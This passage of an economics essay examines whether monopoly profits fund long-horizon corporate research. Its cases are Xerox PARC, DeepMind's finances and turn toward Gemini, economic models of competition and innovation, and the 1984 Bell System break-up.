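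Meanwhile, Xerox was losing its monopoly. The Federal Trade Commission accused it in 1972 of using patents to keep competitors out, and under a 1975 settlement Xerox had to license its copier patents to anyone who asked. Each firm could get three licences free and paid royalties of at most 1.5% of its revenue for any more. Japanese companies such as Canon and Ricoh entered the market with small, cheap copiers, which Xerox had neglected because it charged by the copy and preferred fast machines. Between 1972 and 1977, copier prices fell by more than 30%, and Xerox's share of net new installations dropped from nearly 100% to under 20%.

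Mamrak estimates that Xerox filed between 16 and 30 fewer patents a year after 1975 than it otherwise would have, while other firms filed about 160 more. Losing its patent protection may have weakened Xerox's incentive to invent. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom describe generous budgets and few restrictions at PARC throughout the 1970s, so the effect did not obviously reach the lab.

### Did Xerox waste PARC?

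Xerox is often said to have invented the modern personal computer and let Apple and others make the money, and it did handle the computer badly. In 1981 it launched the Star workstation at $16,995. A system with three users and a printer cost over $100,000. Xerox sold the Star as a complete package through its own sales force, much as it sold copiers.

The story leaves out the laser printer, which Xerox started selling in 1977. It used much of the same technology as a copier and suited the same customers. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom call the resulting business large and profitable but give no figure. Arora and colleagues conclude that inventions like this let Xerox recoup its investment in PARC, at least for a time. The Digital Tonto blog post *We Need to Rethink the Myth of Macintosh and Xerox PARC* goes further and says the printer paid for PARC many times over. Arora and colleagues' more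 cautious claim seems safer without accounts comparing PARC's costs with the printer's profits.

Henry Chesbrough also studied 35 companies that left Xerox's laboratories with its technology over about twenty years from 1979. The best known is 3Com, founded by Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet. Xerox licensed the Ethernet patents to Metcalfe for $1,000 because it wanted the computer maker DEC to adopt Ethernet, so that DEC's machines would work with Xerox's printers. In June 2000, 3Com was worth about 30% more than Xerox.

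That comparison overstates 3Com's success, because technology shares were very expensive in 2000. It also assumes Xerox had an opportunity that did not yet exist, since there was hardly a market for connecting personal computers when Metcalfe left in 1979. 3Com found one after IBM launched its PC in 1981, by selling add-on cards through independent dealers and using an open standard. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom doubt that Ethernet would have developed this way inside Xerox. Of the six spin-offs they examined closely, four created substantial value, all by moving away from Xerox's way of doing business. The other two kept selling complete systems and did poorly. They chose the six to illustrate different approaches, so the success rate means little.

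Xerox could keep much of the value of a printer but very little of the value of a network standard, so PARC looks more like a laboratory with very uneven returns for the company than a waste of money. Copier profits let Xerox wait seven years for the first commercial payoff and tolerate other firms benefiting from its research.

### Profits, threats and delays

| Company | Central research starts or expands | Dominance weakens | Central research shrinks |
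|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 1927, and again in the late 1940s | Gradually, with nylon licensed from 1951 | From the 1990s, closed in 2016 |
| IBM | 1945 to the 1960s | 1980s | Early 1990s |
| Xerox | 1970 | 1972–77 | PARC a separate company from 2002, donated in 2023 |

All three companies built up research when they had money to spend, but often did so in response to a threat. Xerox founded PARC because it expected its copier business to stop growing, and DuPont expanded its research after the war partly because of antitrust pressure. DuPont's 1927 programme fits this pattern less well, since Stine proposed it as an opportunity rather than a defence.

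Research budgets lagged behind the loss of dominance. IBM's planners foresaw the personal computer market in 1976, about 17 years before the big cuts. Some tightening may have come earlier. *Research Scope Narrows* cites an analysis in which IBM's research budget fell by 27% after inflation between 1989 and 1993, and physics recruitment had almost stopped several years before the layoffs. Once the company was losing billions, though, the research division's budget fell by more than a fifth within two years. For IBM, the loss of cash predicts the timing of the cuts much better than the loss of market share.

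The delay was longer at Xerox, which kept PARC for more than 45 years after its copier monopoly ended, then donated it to SRI, the former Stanford Research Institute. Keypoint Intelligence, which follows the printing industry, judged that PARC had by then become a drain on Xerox's money and management. The laser printer probably contributed to the delay, because it began bringing in new profits in 1977, just as competition was reducing those from copiers.

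## Research paid for by search advertising: Google and DeepMind

Google used profits from search advertising to fund DeepMind through years of heavy losses, much as Xerox funded PARC with profits from copiers. But DeepMind turned towards products while Google was still very profitable, and stayed focused on them as Google's profits rose to new highs, so a lack of money is a poor explanation for why its research narrowed.

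DeepMind started in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million, according to *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020). Google already had an AI laboratory in California, Google Brain, which worked more closely with Google's product teams.

### DeepMind's accounts

British companies have to publish annual accounts, so DeepMind's finances are easier to follow than those of most corporate laboratories. Its revenue in 2016 was £40.2 million, all from other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* reports that DeepMind spent £104.7 million on staff that year, up from £44.2 million in 2015. The company paid another £41.1 million for services such as property and computing.

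| DeepMind, £ million | Revenue | Staff costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54 | 200 | −302 |
| 2018 | 103 | 398 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | 468 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | – | 44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 969 | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 595 | 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 826 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,012 | 174 |

Most of DeepMind's early spending went on staff. Staff costs roughly doubled in 2017 and again in 2018, according to Business Insider and Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* puts the workforce at about 1,000, which implies staff costs of nearly £470,000 per employee in 2019.

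DeepMind lost about £1.25 billion between 2017 and 2019 and covered much of it by borrowing from its owner. City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts* reports that by the end of 2018 DeepMind had debts of £1.04 billion due within a year, including £883 million owed to Alphabet. In 2019 Google's Irish subsidiary waived a loan of £1.1 billion, along with the interest. This gave DeepMind little new money to spend, but it meant that Google would never be repaid.

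DeepMind fits premise 1 better than Bell Labs does. No regulator let Google add the cost of research to advertisers' bills, and closing DeepMind in 2019 would have raised Google's profit, at least in the short run. Google formally promised its support only a year at a time, in letters that allowed DeepMind's directors to sign off the accounts. Such letters are routine for subsidiaries that depend on a parent, but they committed Google to much less than the decades of funding Bell Labs could expect from the licence fee.

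### Why the later profits mean little

DeepMind reported its first profit in 2020, after its revenue had more than tripled in a year without any obvious new customers. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* mentions a suggestion of "creative accounting". DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), which covers 2022, contains a more ordinary explanation. DeepMind charged other Alphabet companies for its research by adding a margin to its expenses. A charge between parts of the same company is called a transfer price, and tax authorities generally expect it to resemble what an outsider would pay.

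If DeepMind spends £1 billion and charges its costs plus 8%, it receives £1.08 billion and reports a profit of £80 million. Its profit would double to £160 million if it spent twice as much and discovered nothing, but would stay at £80 million if it spent £1 billion and made a discovery worth £5 billion to Google.

The margin by which DeepMind's revenue exceeds its expenses can also change. It was 7% in 2022 and 19% in 2024, according to the company's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024. As a result, profit rose by more than half in 2024 even though revenue fell by 13%. DeepMind also paid its parent a dividend of £175 million in 2023, which returned to the group some of the fees that Alphabet companies had paid.

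Even the costs are hard to interpret. DeepMind's non-staff expenses fell from about £565 million in 2023 to about £102 million in 2024, and the company attributes the fall in its total expenses to lower charges from other Alphabet companies. Another part of Alphabet probably paid for some of the lab's computing, since a leading AI lab is unlikely to have suddenly needed so much less of it. The accounts also cover only the British company, whereas many of the lab's researchers now work in California. They are good evidence that Google was willing to fund losses up to 2019, but they don't show the full cost of the lab since then or the return on it.

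### What Google got for the money

DeepMind's first famous success was AlphaGo, a program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in 2016. AlphaGo gave Google no product to sell. Google probably gained most from the publicity, which helped it recruit, and from experience with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Rivals could learn from the published methods for free. Reinforcement learning later became a standard part of training language models.

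AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was more useful to the world but not obviously more profitable. DeepMind put its predictions for 200 million proteins in a free database. *Do Not Disturb My Circles* (Dubach, 2026) reports that over 3 million scientists use AlphaFold, and that the spin-off Isomorphic Labs has 18 or 19 drug programmes. Alphabet could earn a great deal if one of these succeeds. So far, biologists and drug companies have received most of the benefit, and rival AI companies have received little.

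Dubach estimates that training AlphaFold 2 cost less than $1 million and concludes that money was never the bottleneck for AI in science. The estimate is slightly low, since running 128 chips for 11 days at the quoted $32 an hour each would cost $1.08 million. It also covers only the final training run. DeepMind was spending more than £400 million a year on staff while it developed AlphaFold, without knowing which of its projects would succeed. A company with only $1 million could not have paid for the research that led to AlphaFold.

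The most valuable result came from Google's other laboratory, Google Brain. In 2017 its researchers and others in the company published the transformer, a neural network design that learns which words in a passage are relevant to which others. Google used it to improve search and translation, and OpenAI used it to build its GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) models.

Like AT&T with the transistor, Google could keep only a small share of the transformer's value. Unlike the transistor, the transformer also helped rivals compete with its inventor's main business, because chatbots answer questions that people would otherwise have typed into Google. A commenter on Kling's blog post had predicted part of this, writing that Google's AI would become a tool for every engineer and that Google's monopoly would not let it own every use. Google DeepMind has since become more cautious about what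 it publishes.

Google also got many smaller improvements to its own operations, including, according to Thomson, more energy-efficient data centres and better travel time estimates in Google Maps. A later system called AlphaEvolve recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, according to Dubach. For a company that spends $100 billion a year on computing, this would be worth $700 million, or about half of DeepMind's reported expenses in 2024. A company of Google's size can therefore recover a lot of research spending from improvements that would be worth little to a small company.

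### After ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red" (Nolan 2026, *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO*). In 2023 it merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. The lab's main job was to build Gemini to compete with the models behind ChatGPT.

DeepMind also changed how it described itself. Its accounts for 2022 give its mission as to "solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". The mission in the next year's accounts, DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), is to build AI responsibly and "improve billions of people's lives", with no mention of science. Mission statements are weak evidence, but Hassabis has been blunt about the change. In remarks that Dubach quotes, he said he would have preferred to keep AI in the lab for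 longer and have "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer". His ideal was a careful scientific collaboration, which might have taken a decade or two longer to reach general AI.

Google remained under pressure after the merger. Gemini 3 overtook its rivals in 2025, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. By the summer of 2026 Google was behind again, especially in coding, and Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals moved ahead in coding and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). If the engineer was right, the threat to search had narrowed Google's product research as well as its science.

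In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman, focusing on science and long-term strategy. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the lab and reports directly to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Several engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing its independence, which Google denied. By late November the lab had a new family of Gemini models, including Argon, Carbon and Neon. Kavukcuoglu says in Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) that AI's growing role in its own development has sped up the work and helped Gemini compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

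### Alphabet's profits

Alphabet's net profit fell just before the merger, from about $76 billion in 2021 to about $60 billion in 2022, and this may have made its managers less patient. But DeepMind's reported expenses in 2022 were only about £1 billion, and the lab kept its focus on products after profits recovered. Dubach puts Alphabet's annual profit more recently at $132 billion. The table compares Alphabet's latest quarterly results with those of a year earlier, with figures from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

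| Alphabet, third quarter, $ billion | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 102.3 | 127.6 |
| Revenue from search and related products | 56.6 | 63.4 |
| Operating profit | 31.2 | 40.6 |
| Operating margin | 30.5% | 31.8% |
| Operating profit of Google Cloud | 3.6 | 11.1 |
| Net profit | 35.0 | 26.5 |

Net profit fell because Alphabet's investments in other companies lost $8.7 billion in value, after gaining $10.7 billion in the same quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet gained $99 billion from stakes in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), a Chinese news report. Operating profit, now about $440 million a day, is a better guide to what Alphabet can spend on research. Less than four days of it would cover the $1.5 billion loan that Google waived in 2019.

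Search still brings in half of Alphabet's revenue, but about four fifths of the growth in operating profit came from Google Cloud, which rents out computing and AI systems. Google has therefore recovered some of the value of the transformer through its cloud business, which few people would have predicted in 2017.

The search business shows some signs of slowing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that growth in clicks on Google's advertisements fell below its 11% average for the first nine months of the year, while the price per click rose by 4%. The price increase is consistent with market power, though advertisers may also be paying for better-targeted advertisements. Four years after ChatGPT's release, competition from chatbots had not yet reduced Alphabet's margins.

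### The science that remains

Google DeepMind still does long-horizon science. Since the merger it has released AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, and GNoME, which identified 2.2 million possible new crystal structures. Isomorphic Labs continues its work on drugs. DeepMind's accounts do not separate spending on science from spending on Gemini. Its British staff costs rose by 70% between 2022 and 2024, so spending on science may have grown even as science's share of the lab's work fell.

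There are also signs of decline. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers have also moved there. Google DeepMind's website lists Gemini and its other models ahead of its research, and the breakthroughs near the top include AlphaGo, which is ten years old. In his new role, Hassabis could protect the remaining science, or he could be a distinguished advocate for it who no longer controls the lab's staff and computers.

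### Why the horizon shortened

The threat to search explains the change better than a lack of money does. Suppose Google can assign a team of researchers either to a science project worth an expected $100 million a year or to improving its chatbot. Without a serious rival, the better chatbot adds $20 million a year, so the team does science. Then a rival appears that could take 1% of Google's search revenue, or about $2.5 billion a year at the current rate. If the team can prevent a tenth of that loss, working on the chatbot is worth $250 million a year, so Google moves the team before it has lost any revenue to the rival.

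Google could have done both with unlimited researchers, but experienced people, computing capacity and managers' attention were all scarce. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks to catch up, and another said Google usually responds to a failing project with a reorganisation that moves computing and priorities elsewhere. Dubach similarly concludes that DeepMind lost its focus even though it kept its funding.

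The timing mostly supports this reading. Alphabet's profit was already lower in 2022, but Google declared its code red only after ChatGPT came out. Hassabis says that DeepMind had "fairly equivalent systems" by then and had chosen not to release them, so the main change in late 2022 was the competition. But Google also learned from ChatGPT how many people wanted a chatbot, and Hassabis admits that language proved easier for AI than even optimists had expected. Even without rivals, Google would probably have moved some researchers to products once it knew this, only more slowly.

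Threats had the opposite effect at DuPont and Xerox, which started or expanded long-horizon research in response. Those companies expected to have years to find new products, while Google thought it might have months. Research that pays off in ten years does not help a company that is already losing customers to a rival.

This fits poorly with premise 5, that margin compression causes cuts. Alphabet's operating margin was higher in 2026 than a year earlier, and protecting it further would not have given Hassabis the extra decade. A policy that kept rivals away from search might have, but it would also have prevented everything those rivals built.

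Lack of money could still become part of the explanation. Rijo reports that Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments, some stretching past 2031. The total equals nearly seven years of operating profit at the current rate. If much of this is for data centres and chips needed to keep up with rivals, Alphabet's spare cash may be shrinking while its reported profit grows. Shrinking cash cannot explain the code red of 2022, which came before most of the spending, but it could make a future project like AlphaFold harder to fund.

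## Whether market power raises research spending

DuPont, IBM, Xerox and Google all had market power when they did their best-known research, but we can't tell from their histories that market power was the cause, because successful research also creates dominant firms, as System/360 did for IBM and the 914 copier did for Xerox. Premise 2 is that the same firms would have done much less research if they had faced more competition. Economists have argued about versions of this claim since Joseph Schumpeter's books of the 1930s and 1940s, and have tested them on whole industries rather than a few famous companies.

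### Size and market power

The Schumpeterian hypothesis claims both that large firms are better placed to do research than small ones and that a firm does more research when it has market power, meaning few serious competitors. Size and market power often go together, but a supermarket chain can have enormous sales and thin margins, and a small drug company with one patented medicine can charge far more than the medicine costs to make.

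A larger firm gains more from research that improves production because it saves money on every unit it sells. Suppose research costing $40 million would cut the cost of a product by $1 a unit. A firm that sells 50 million units would save $50 million, so it does the research. If ten firms each sell 5 million units, each would save only $5 million, so none does the research unless it can sell the process to the others. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, reviews decades of theory and evidence and finds modest support for this pattern in production methods. For new products, he finds little evidence that monopoly helps and some evidence that competition does.

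Large firms can also pool the risks of research, though Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) calls this an imperfect solution.

In 1987 the economists Wesley Cohen, Richard Levin and David Mowery tested the size claim with data on individual lines of business within American companies. Larger businesses were more likely to do some research and development. But among businesses that did any, the larger ones did not spend a larger share of their sales on it, and industry mattered far more than size. If that holds, ten companies that do research would together spend about as much on it as one company ten times their size. The comparison leaves out projects that need a bigger budget than any of the ten smaller companies could afford.

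### What a monopolist gains from an invention

Market power can weaken the incentive to invent. Suppose a product costs $10 a unit to make. Nobody buys it at $14, and each $1 off the price adds 25 million units to sales. A monopolist maximizes profit by charging $12, selling 50 million units and earning $100 million. With a new process that lowers the cost to $9, the monopolist would charge $11.50, sell 62.5 million units and earn about $156 million. So the process is worth about $56 million to the monopolist.

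An outsider who patents the same process can charge just under $10, a price the old producer cannot match without losing money. At that price the outsider sells about 100 million units at a profit of almost $1 each, earning about $100 million. This is less than the monopolist would earn with the new process, but the outsider has no existing profit to lose. If the research costs $70 million, the outsider does it but the monopolist doesn't. This is Arrow's replacement effect, which he proved holds for any cost saving as long as the inventor can stop others from using the process without paying.

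The replacement effect matters less for bigger inventions. A process that cut the cost from $10 to $5 would be worth $406 million to the monopolist and $506 million to the outsider. The monopolist's gain would be 80% of the outsider's, compared with 56% for the smaller improvement. The effect disappears when the invention is unrelated to what the firm already sells, as with Ethernet, which did not replace any of Xerox's copiers. The effect is therefore a better reason to expect a monopolist to improve its main product slowly, as AT&T did with telephones, than to expect it to do little long-horizon research.

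New products complicate the result further, because a monopolist can sell the old version at a low price and the new one at a higher price. Gilbert describes models in which selling both makes the new product worth more to the monopolist than to a newcomer who can sell only the new version.

Arrow's monopolist is protected from newcomers. Arrow treats a firm with a temporary lead from an earlier invention, which it could lose to someone else's invention, as closer to a competitive firm. The Bell System fits Arrow's description of a monopolist well, but today's leading AI labs do not, even if some earn high profits for a while.

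Arrow acknowledged that a monopolist may capture more of the value of its inventions, and this should matter most for basic research. Gilbert's survey similarly finds that competition generally strengthens the incentive to invent when the inventor gets exclusive rights and weakens it when anyone can find and use the same idea. Firms can rarely own the results of basic research, so economic theory is more favourable to premise 2 than the replacement effect alone would suggest.

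### Paying to stay a monopolist

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked what a monopolist would do if an outsider might patent the new process first. In the hypothetical market, an outsider with the patent would undercut the monopolist and eliminate its $100 million profit. The monopolist therefore compares a profit of $156 million if it gets the patent with no profit if the outsider does.

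| Who might get the $9 process | Profit without it, $ million | Profit with it, $ million | Gain, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist with no possible rival | 100 | 156 | 56 |
| Outsider | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Monopolist, if an outsider will otherwise get it | 0 | 156 | 156 |

The outsider would spend at most $100 million to win the patent, and the monopolist would spend up to $156 million to prevent that. One firm that controls the whole market earns more than two firms competing for it, so the monopolist can always outspend the outsider. If the firm that spends the most is sure to get the patent, the monopolist wins it and remains a monopolist.

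Research is rarely that predictable. The economist Jennifer Reinganum assumed instead that spending more only improves a firm's chances, which brings back the replacement effect. Suppose the monopolist thinks an outsider has a 10% chance of getting the process if the monopolist does nothing. Doing nothing is then worth $90 million on average, so the research would gain the monopolist $66 million, less than the $70 million it costs. If the outsider's chance is 20%, the gain rises to $76 million and the monopolist goes ahead. A monopolist that feels safe will therefore skip research that a slightly more worried one would fund. Google seems to have felt safe before ChatGPT, when it had chatbots it had chosen not to release.

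Reinganum found that a monopolist spends less than its challengers on inventions that would make the old technology obsolete. For smaller improvements the monopolist can spend more, and according to Gilbert, plausible cases in which it spends more than twice as much as a potential entrant are easy to construct.

A monopolist can also let somebody else do the research and buy the result. An outsider with the process could earn $100 million by competing, but the process is worth $156 million to the monopolist, so both gain from a sale at any price in between. In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Salant (1982) argues that once firms can sell their patents, an outsider who is better at research than the monopolist always wins the patent race. The monopolist then uses its profits to buy the patent instead of funding its own laboratory. DuPont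 got most of its main products of 1920 to 1950 from outside inventors, and Google bought DeepMind four years after DeepMind was founded.

Some evidence suggests that dominant firms invent to keep rivals out. Blundell, Griffith and Van Reenen (1999), in *Market share, market value and innovation*, studied British manufacturers and found that an innovation added more to a company's stock market value when the company had a larger market share. They considered this consistent with dominant firms innovating before a rival could. But they also found that competition tended to increase innovation. Both findings would make sense if dominant firms had rivals close behind them.

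This motive explains research that a rival might otherwise complete first, such as DuPont's project to patent alternatives to cellophane. It explains Shannon's information theory less well, because AT&T had no telephone rival close to publishing a similar theory.

### Evenly matched firms and laggards

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) presents a model in which innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases from a low level, forming an upside-down U on a graph. This happens because competition encourages a firm to innovate when it is level with its rival and discourages it when it has fallen behind.

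In a version of the invented market with two firms, both make the product for $10. If they compete weakly, they keep the price at $12 and split the monopoly profit, earning $50 million each. If they compete fiercely, they push the price down to $10 and earn nothing. A firm that gets the $9 process can undercut its rival and earn $100 million in either case. The process therefore adds $50 million to the firm's profit when competition is weak and $100 million when it is fierce.

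Now suppose one firm already has the $9 process and the other still produces at $10 and earns nothing. If the laggard catches up and competition is weak, the two firms share $156 million. If competition is fierce, they push the price down to $9, so the laggard still earns nothing and doesn't recover what it spent on research.

| Gain from getting the $9 process, $ million | Weak competition | Fierce competition |
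|---|---|---|
| Firm level with its rival | 50 | 100 |
| Firm behind its rival | 78 | 0 |

If research costs $70 million, fierce competition makes it profitable for a firm level with its rival to invest and unprofitable for a firm that is behind. In the full model, the firm that is behind has slightly more incentive to invest, because if it catches up it may later get ahead.

Competition also affects total innovation by changing how many industries have evenly matched firms. When competition is weak, evenly matched firms have little reason to innovate, so most industries stay that way, and somewhat more competition spurs them to innovate. When competition is fierce, one firm soon gets ahead and the other stops trying to catch up. Most industries then have a leader and a laggard, and more competition discourages the laggard further.

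This is relevant to the argument for leaving AI labs' market power alone. Goldstein and Salib cite a 1992 model by Aghion and Howitt in which competition always reduces innovation, because it shrinks the reward. In the 2005 model, easier copying keeps rivals closer together, which raises the level of competition at which innovation peaks. Goldstein and Salib stress how cheaply followers catch up in AI. If they are right, the 2005 model gives less reason to protect the labs' profits than the 1992 one. The 2005 model fits AI only roughly, though, because it assumes that a firm already ahead never innovates.

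### Evidence from Britain and America

Aghion and colleagues tested their model on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They counted the companies' US patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. To measure competition, they subtracted an 8.5% return on capital from each company's operating profit and divided the result by its sales, which gives roughly its excess profit as a share of revenue. They considered an industry more competitive when its average was lower.

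The fitted curve peaks where excess profit is about 5% of sales, close to the typical level in the data. The table gives other points on the curve.

| Excess profit as a share of sales, industry average | Patents, compared with the peak |
|---|---|
| 15% | 15% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 5% | 100% |
| 0% | 56% |

If the curve is taken literally, an industry whose excess profit fell from 15% of sales to 5% would produce nearly seven times as many patents, after weighting. If excess profit then fell from 5% to nothing, the number of weighted patents would drop by more than two fifths. Premise 2 fits only this second case, where margins are already thin. Xerox in 1972 and Google today had much wider margins, so if the curve extends that far, stronger competition would increase their patenting. Loss-making AI labs would be at or beyond the low-profit end of the curve, where little can be inferred from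 the data.

A curve like this could appear even if competition had no effect on innovation. A successful invention raises a firm's profits, which makes its industry look less competitive. Gilbert also cites the economist John Sutton's argument that when the fixed costs of entering an industry are very high, only a few firms can earn enough to cover them, so expensive research can itself produce a concentrated industry. Aghion and colleagues still found an inverted U when they used changes in government policy to address this problem, including Margaret Thatcher's privatisations, the European single market, and orders from Britain's competition authority in industries such as brewing and razor blades. These policies changed competition for reasons that had little obvious connection with an industry's inventions.

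Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, had doubts about the result because the curve fitted the data poorly in its declining part and its formula did not allow innovation to level off without falling. *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”* (Gelman, 2025) reanalysed the data with a more flexible formula and found a probability of over 99% that patents first rise with competition and then fall. But that probability depends on assuming that all 17 industries have a curve of the same shape. There is no strong reason to expect postal services and machinery to respond to competition in the same way, so the inverted U may be a poor guide to any particular industry.

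Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a different pattern among listed manufacturers in the United States. More competition went with slightly fewer patents, and the result held under many different assumptions. The study used exchange rates to separate the effect of competition from other influences. When the dollar rises, imports become cheaper and American manufacturers face more competition, regardless of their own research. Hashmi suggests that British firms were more evenly matched than American ones, so competition discouraged fewer of them, and finds support for this in the data. Differences between the samples could also explain the contrast. Since nearly all the laboratories in this history were American, Hashmi's result is the better statistical support for premise 2, but the effect is mild.

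Studies of competition from Chinese exports again found different results in Europe and America. In 2016 Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen reported that European firms exposed to more Chinese competition increased their patenting, though later critics argued that this finding was fragile. In 2020 David Autor and colleagues found that American firms more exposed to Chinese imports patented less and cut their research and development. But imports also reduced these firms' sales. A firm that has lost a fifth of its customers may cut research because it is smaller, even if its margins and incentive to invent are unchanged.

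### Patents and long-horizon research

These studies mostly count patents, whereas premise 2 is about long-horizon research. Aghion and colleagues repeated their analysis with research and development spending and found the same shape, but the result was not statistically significant, partly because British companies did not have to report this spending before 1990. Even a clear result would have been little evidence about long-horizon research, because most of the money goes to development. In the early 1990s, IBM's research division accounted for only 11% of the company's total research and development spending.

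Patents have a different weakness, because they cover inventions that somebody expects to use, and much of the work that made corporate laboratories famous did not produce inventions of that kind. Shannon's theory was mathematics, and DeepMind gave away its protein predictions. Timing is also a problem, because the main British analysis compared patents with profit margins in the same year. Averages over five years gave a similar curve, but five years is still short for research like this, since Bell Labs hired Shockley more than a decade before its researchers invented the transistor.

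Total spending and patents can even move in the opposite direction from long-horizon research. Arora and colleagues report that basic and applied research fell from about 30% of American business research and development in 1985 to below 20% in 2015. Between 1980 and 2006, the number of scientific articles per firm also fell by 20% a decade among listed companies that did research and development, and by more than 30% a decade in the most influential journals. Yet total research and development spending and patenting both grew.

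Arora and colleagues attribute the decline partly to stronger competition, along with shorter product lifetimes, more demanding investors, and the growing supply of ideas from universities and small firms. If they are right, competition can increase patenting while reducing long-horizon research. For example, when Google moved researchers from science to Gemini, it may well have increased innovation by the measures these studies use. A better test of premise 2 would track the research itself, as economists have done for the break-up of the Bell System and for firms whose cash flow suddenly fell.

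## What happened to research when monopolies ended

The 1984 break-up of the Bell System is the best available test of what happens to long-horizon research when a monopoly ends. American inventors patented more telecommunications inventions afterwards. Bell Labs kept about the same number of researchers for years, but it began shifting to shorter-term work in 1990 and shrank drastically when its new owner ran into financial trouble around 2001.

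The US Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, accusing it of using its local telephone companies to shut out competitors in long-distance calls and equipment. AT&T settled in January 1982 and two years later gave up the local companies, which became seven independent regional companies, the "Baby Bells". AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs, but lost the licence fee. The Baby Bells could buy equipment from anyone, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

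### More patents, from more companies

Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, estimated the effect on invention by comparing closely related technologies. They used the patent office's narrow technology groups and counted a group as telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. They then compared these groups with others in the same wider category. Within digital transmission, for example, data switching networks counted as telecommunications, but cryptography did not because Bell had only one patent in it. Patenting in the two sets of groups had followed similar trends since 1970, so a gap that opened after the settlement was probably due to the break-up.

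From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19% more patents in the Bell technologies than expected from the comparison groups, or an extra 1,065 a year. The uncertainty is wide, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 31%. Companies outside the former Bell System produced the increase, and about half of it came from companies that already had patents in the same field. Inventors also tried more approaches, as the number of narrow subfields with at least one new patent in a year rose by 7%, or by 8.9% excluding Bell's own patents.

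No other company was much like Bell, so Watzinger and Schnitzer built an artificial one from 49% of IBM's patents, 40% of Kodak's and 11% of General Electric's, a mixture that had tracked Bell's patenting up to 1981. Bell and its successors then filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this mixture, a drop equal to 24% of Bell's earlier average. Their high-impact patents, meaning the most cited tenth in each field and year, rose by about 16 a year relative to a similar mixture of companies, from an average of 42.5. The comparison is flawed because IBM may have changed its behaviour too, after the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement.

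A new federal patent court, created in 1982, may also have encouraged companies to patent more without inventing more. But telecommunications companies outside the Bell System raised their research and development spending from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983, so they seem to have been trying harder to invent. Watzinger and Schnitzer also found 15% more patents in oil-related technologies after the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911. Together these results are good evidence that the Bell monopoly had held back other inventors.

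The patent data are much weaker evidence about Bell's long-horizon research. Noll's *Report of Workshop on Basic Research in Telecommunication* (2003) puts the usual delay between basic research and its practical use at 10 to 20 years. The data end in 1990, so many of the later patents probably drew on science that Bell's subscribers had paid for before 1984.

If Bell Labs had stopped starting long-term projects in 1984, the change would hardly have shown in patents filed by 1990. The physicist Linn Mollenauer, for example, spent about a decade there on solitons, pulses of light that keep their shape as they travel along a glass fibre. AT&T's developers became interested only when a new amplifier, invented in Britain, made solitons practical for undersea cables.

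Another weakness of the measure of high-impact patents is that it ranks each patent against others from the same field and year, so Bell could keep its rank while the whole field became less ambitious. Watzinger and Schnitzer also mention four Nobel prizes and three Turing awards, the highest honour in computer science, for work at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990. Those awards show that excellent science continued for a while, but the period starts two years before the break-up took effect.

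### Bell Labs after the break-up

Researchers noticed little change at first. In *Inside Bell Labs*, Begley (1988) reported that they had "never felt freer", although some laboratory heads already saw major changes. *Bell Labs Reorganizes Research for More Competitive Environment* (Physics Today, 1991) reported that Bell Labs still had about 1,200 researchers seven years after the break-up. Its total budget had grown from $1.6 billion in 1981 to $2.9 billion, and research still received about 10% of it.

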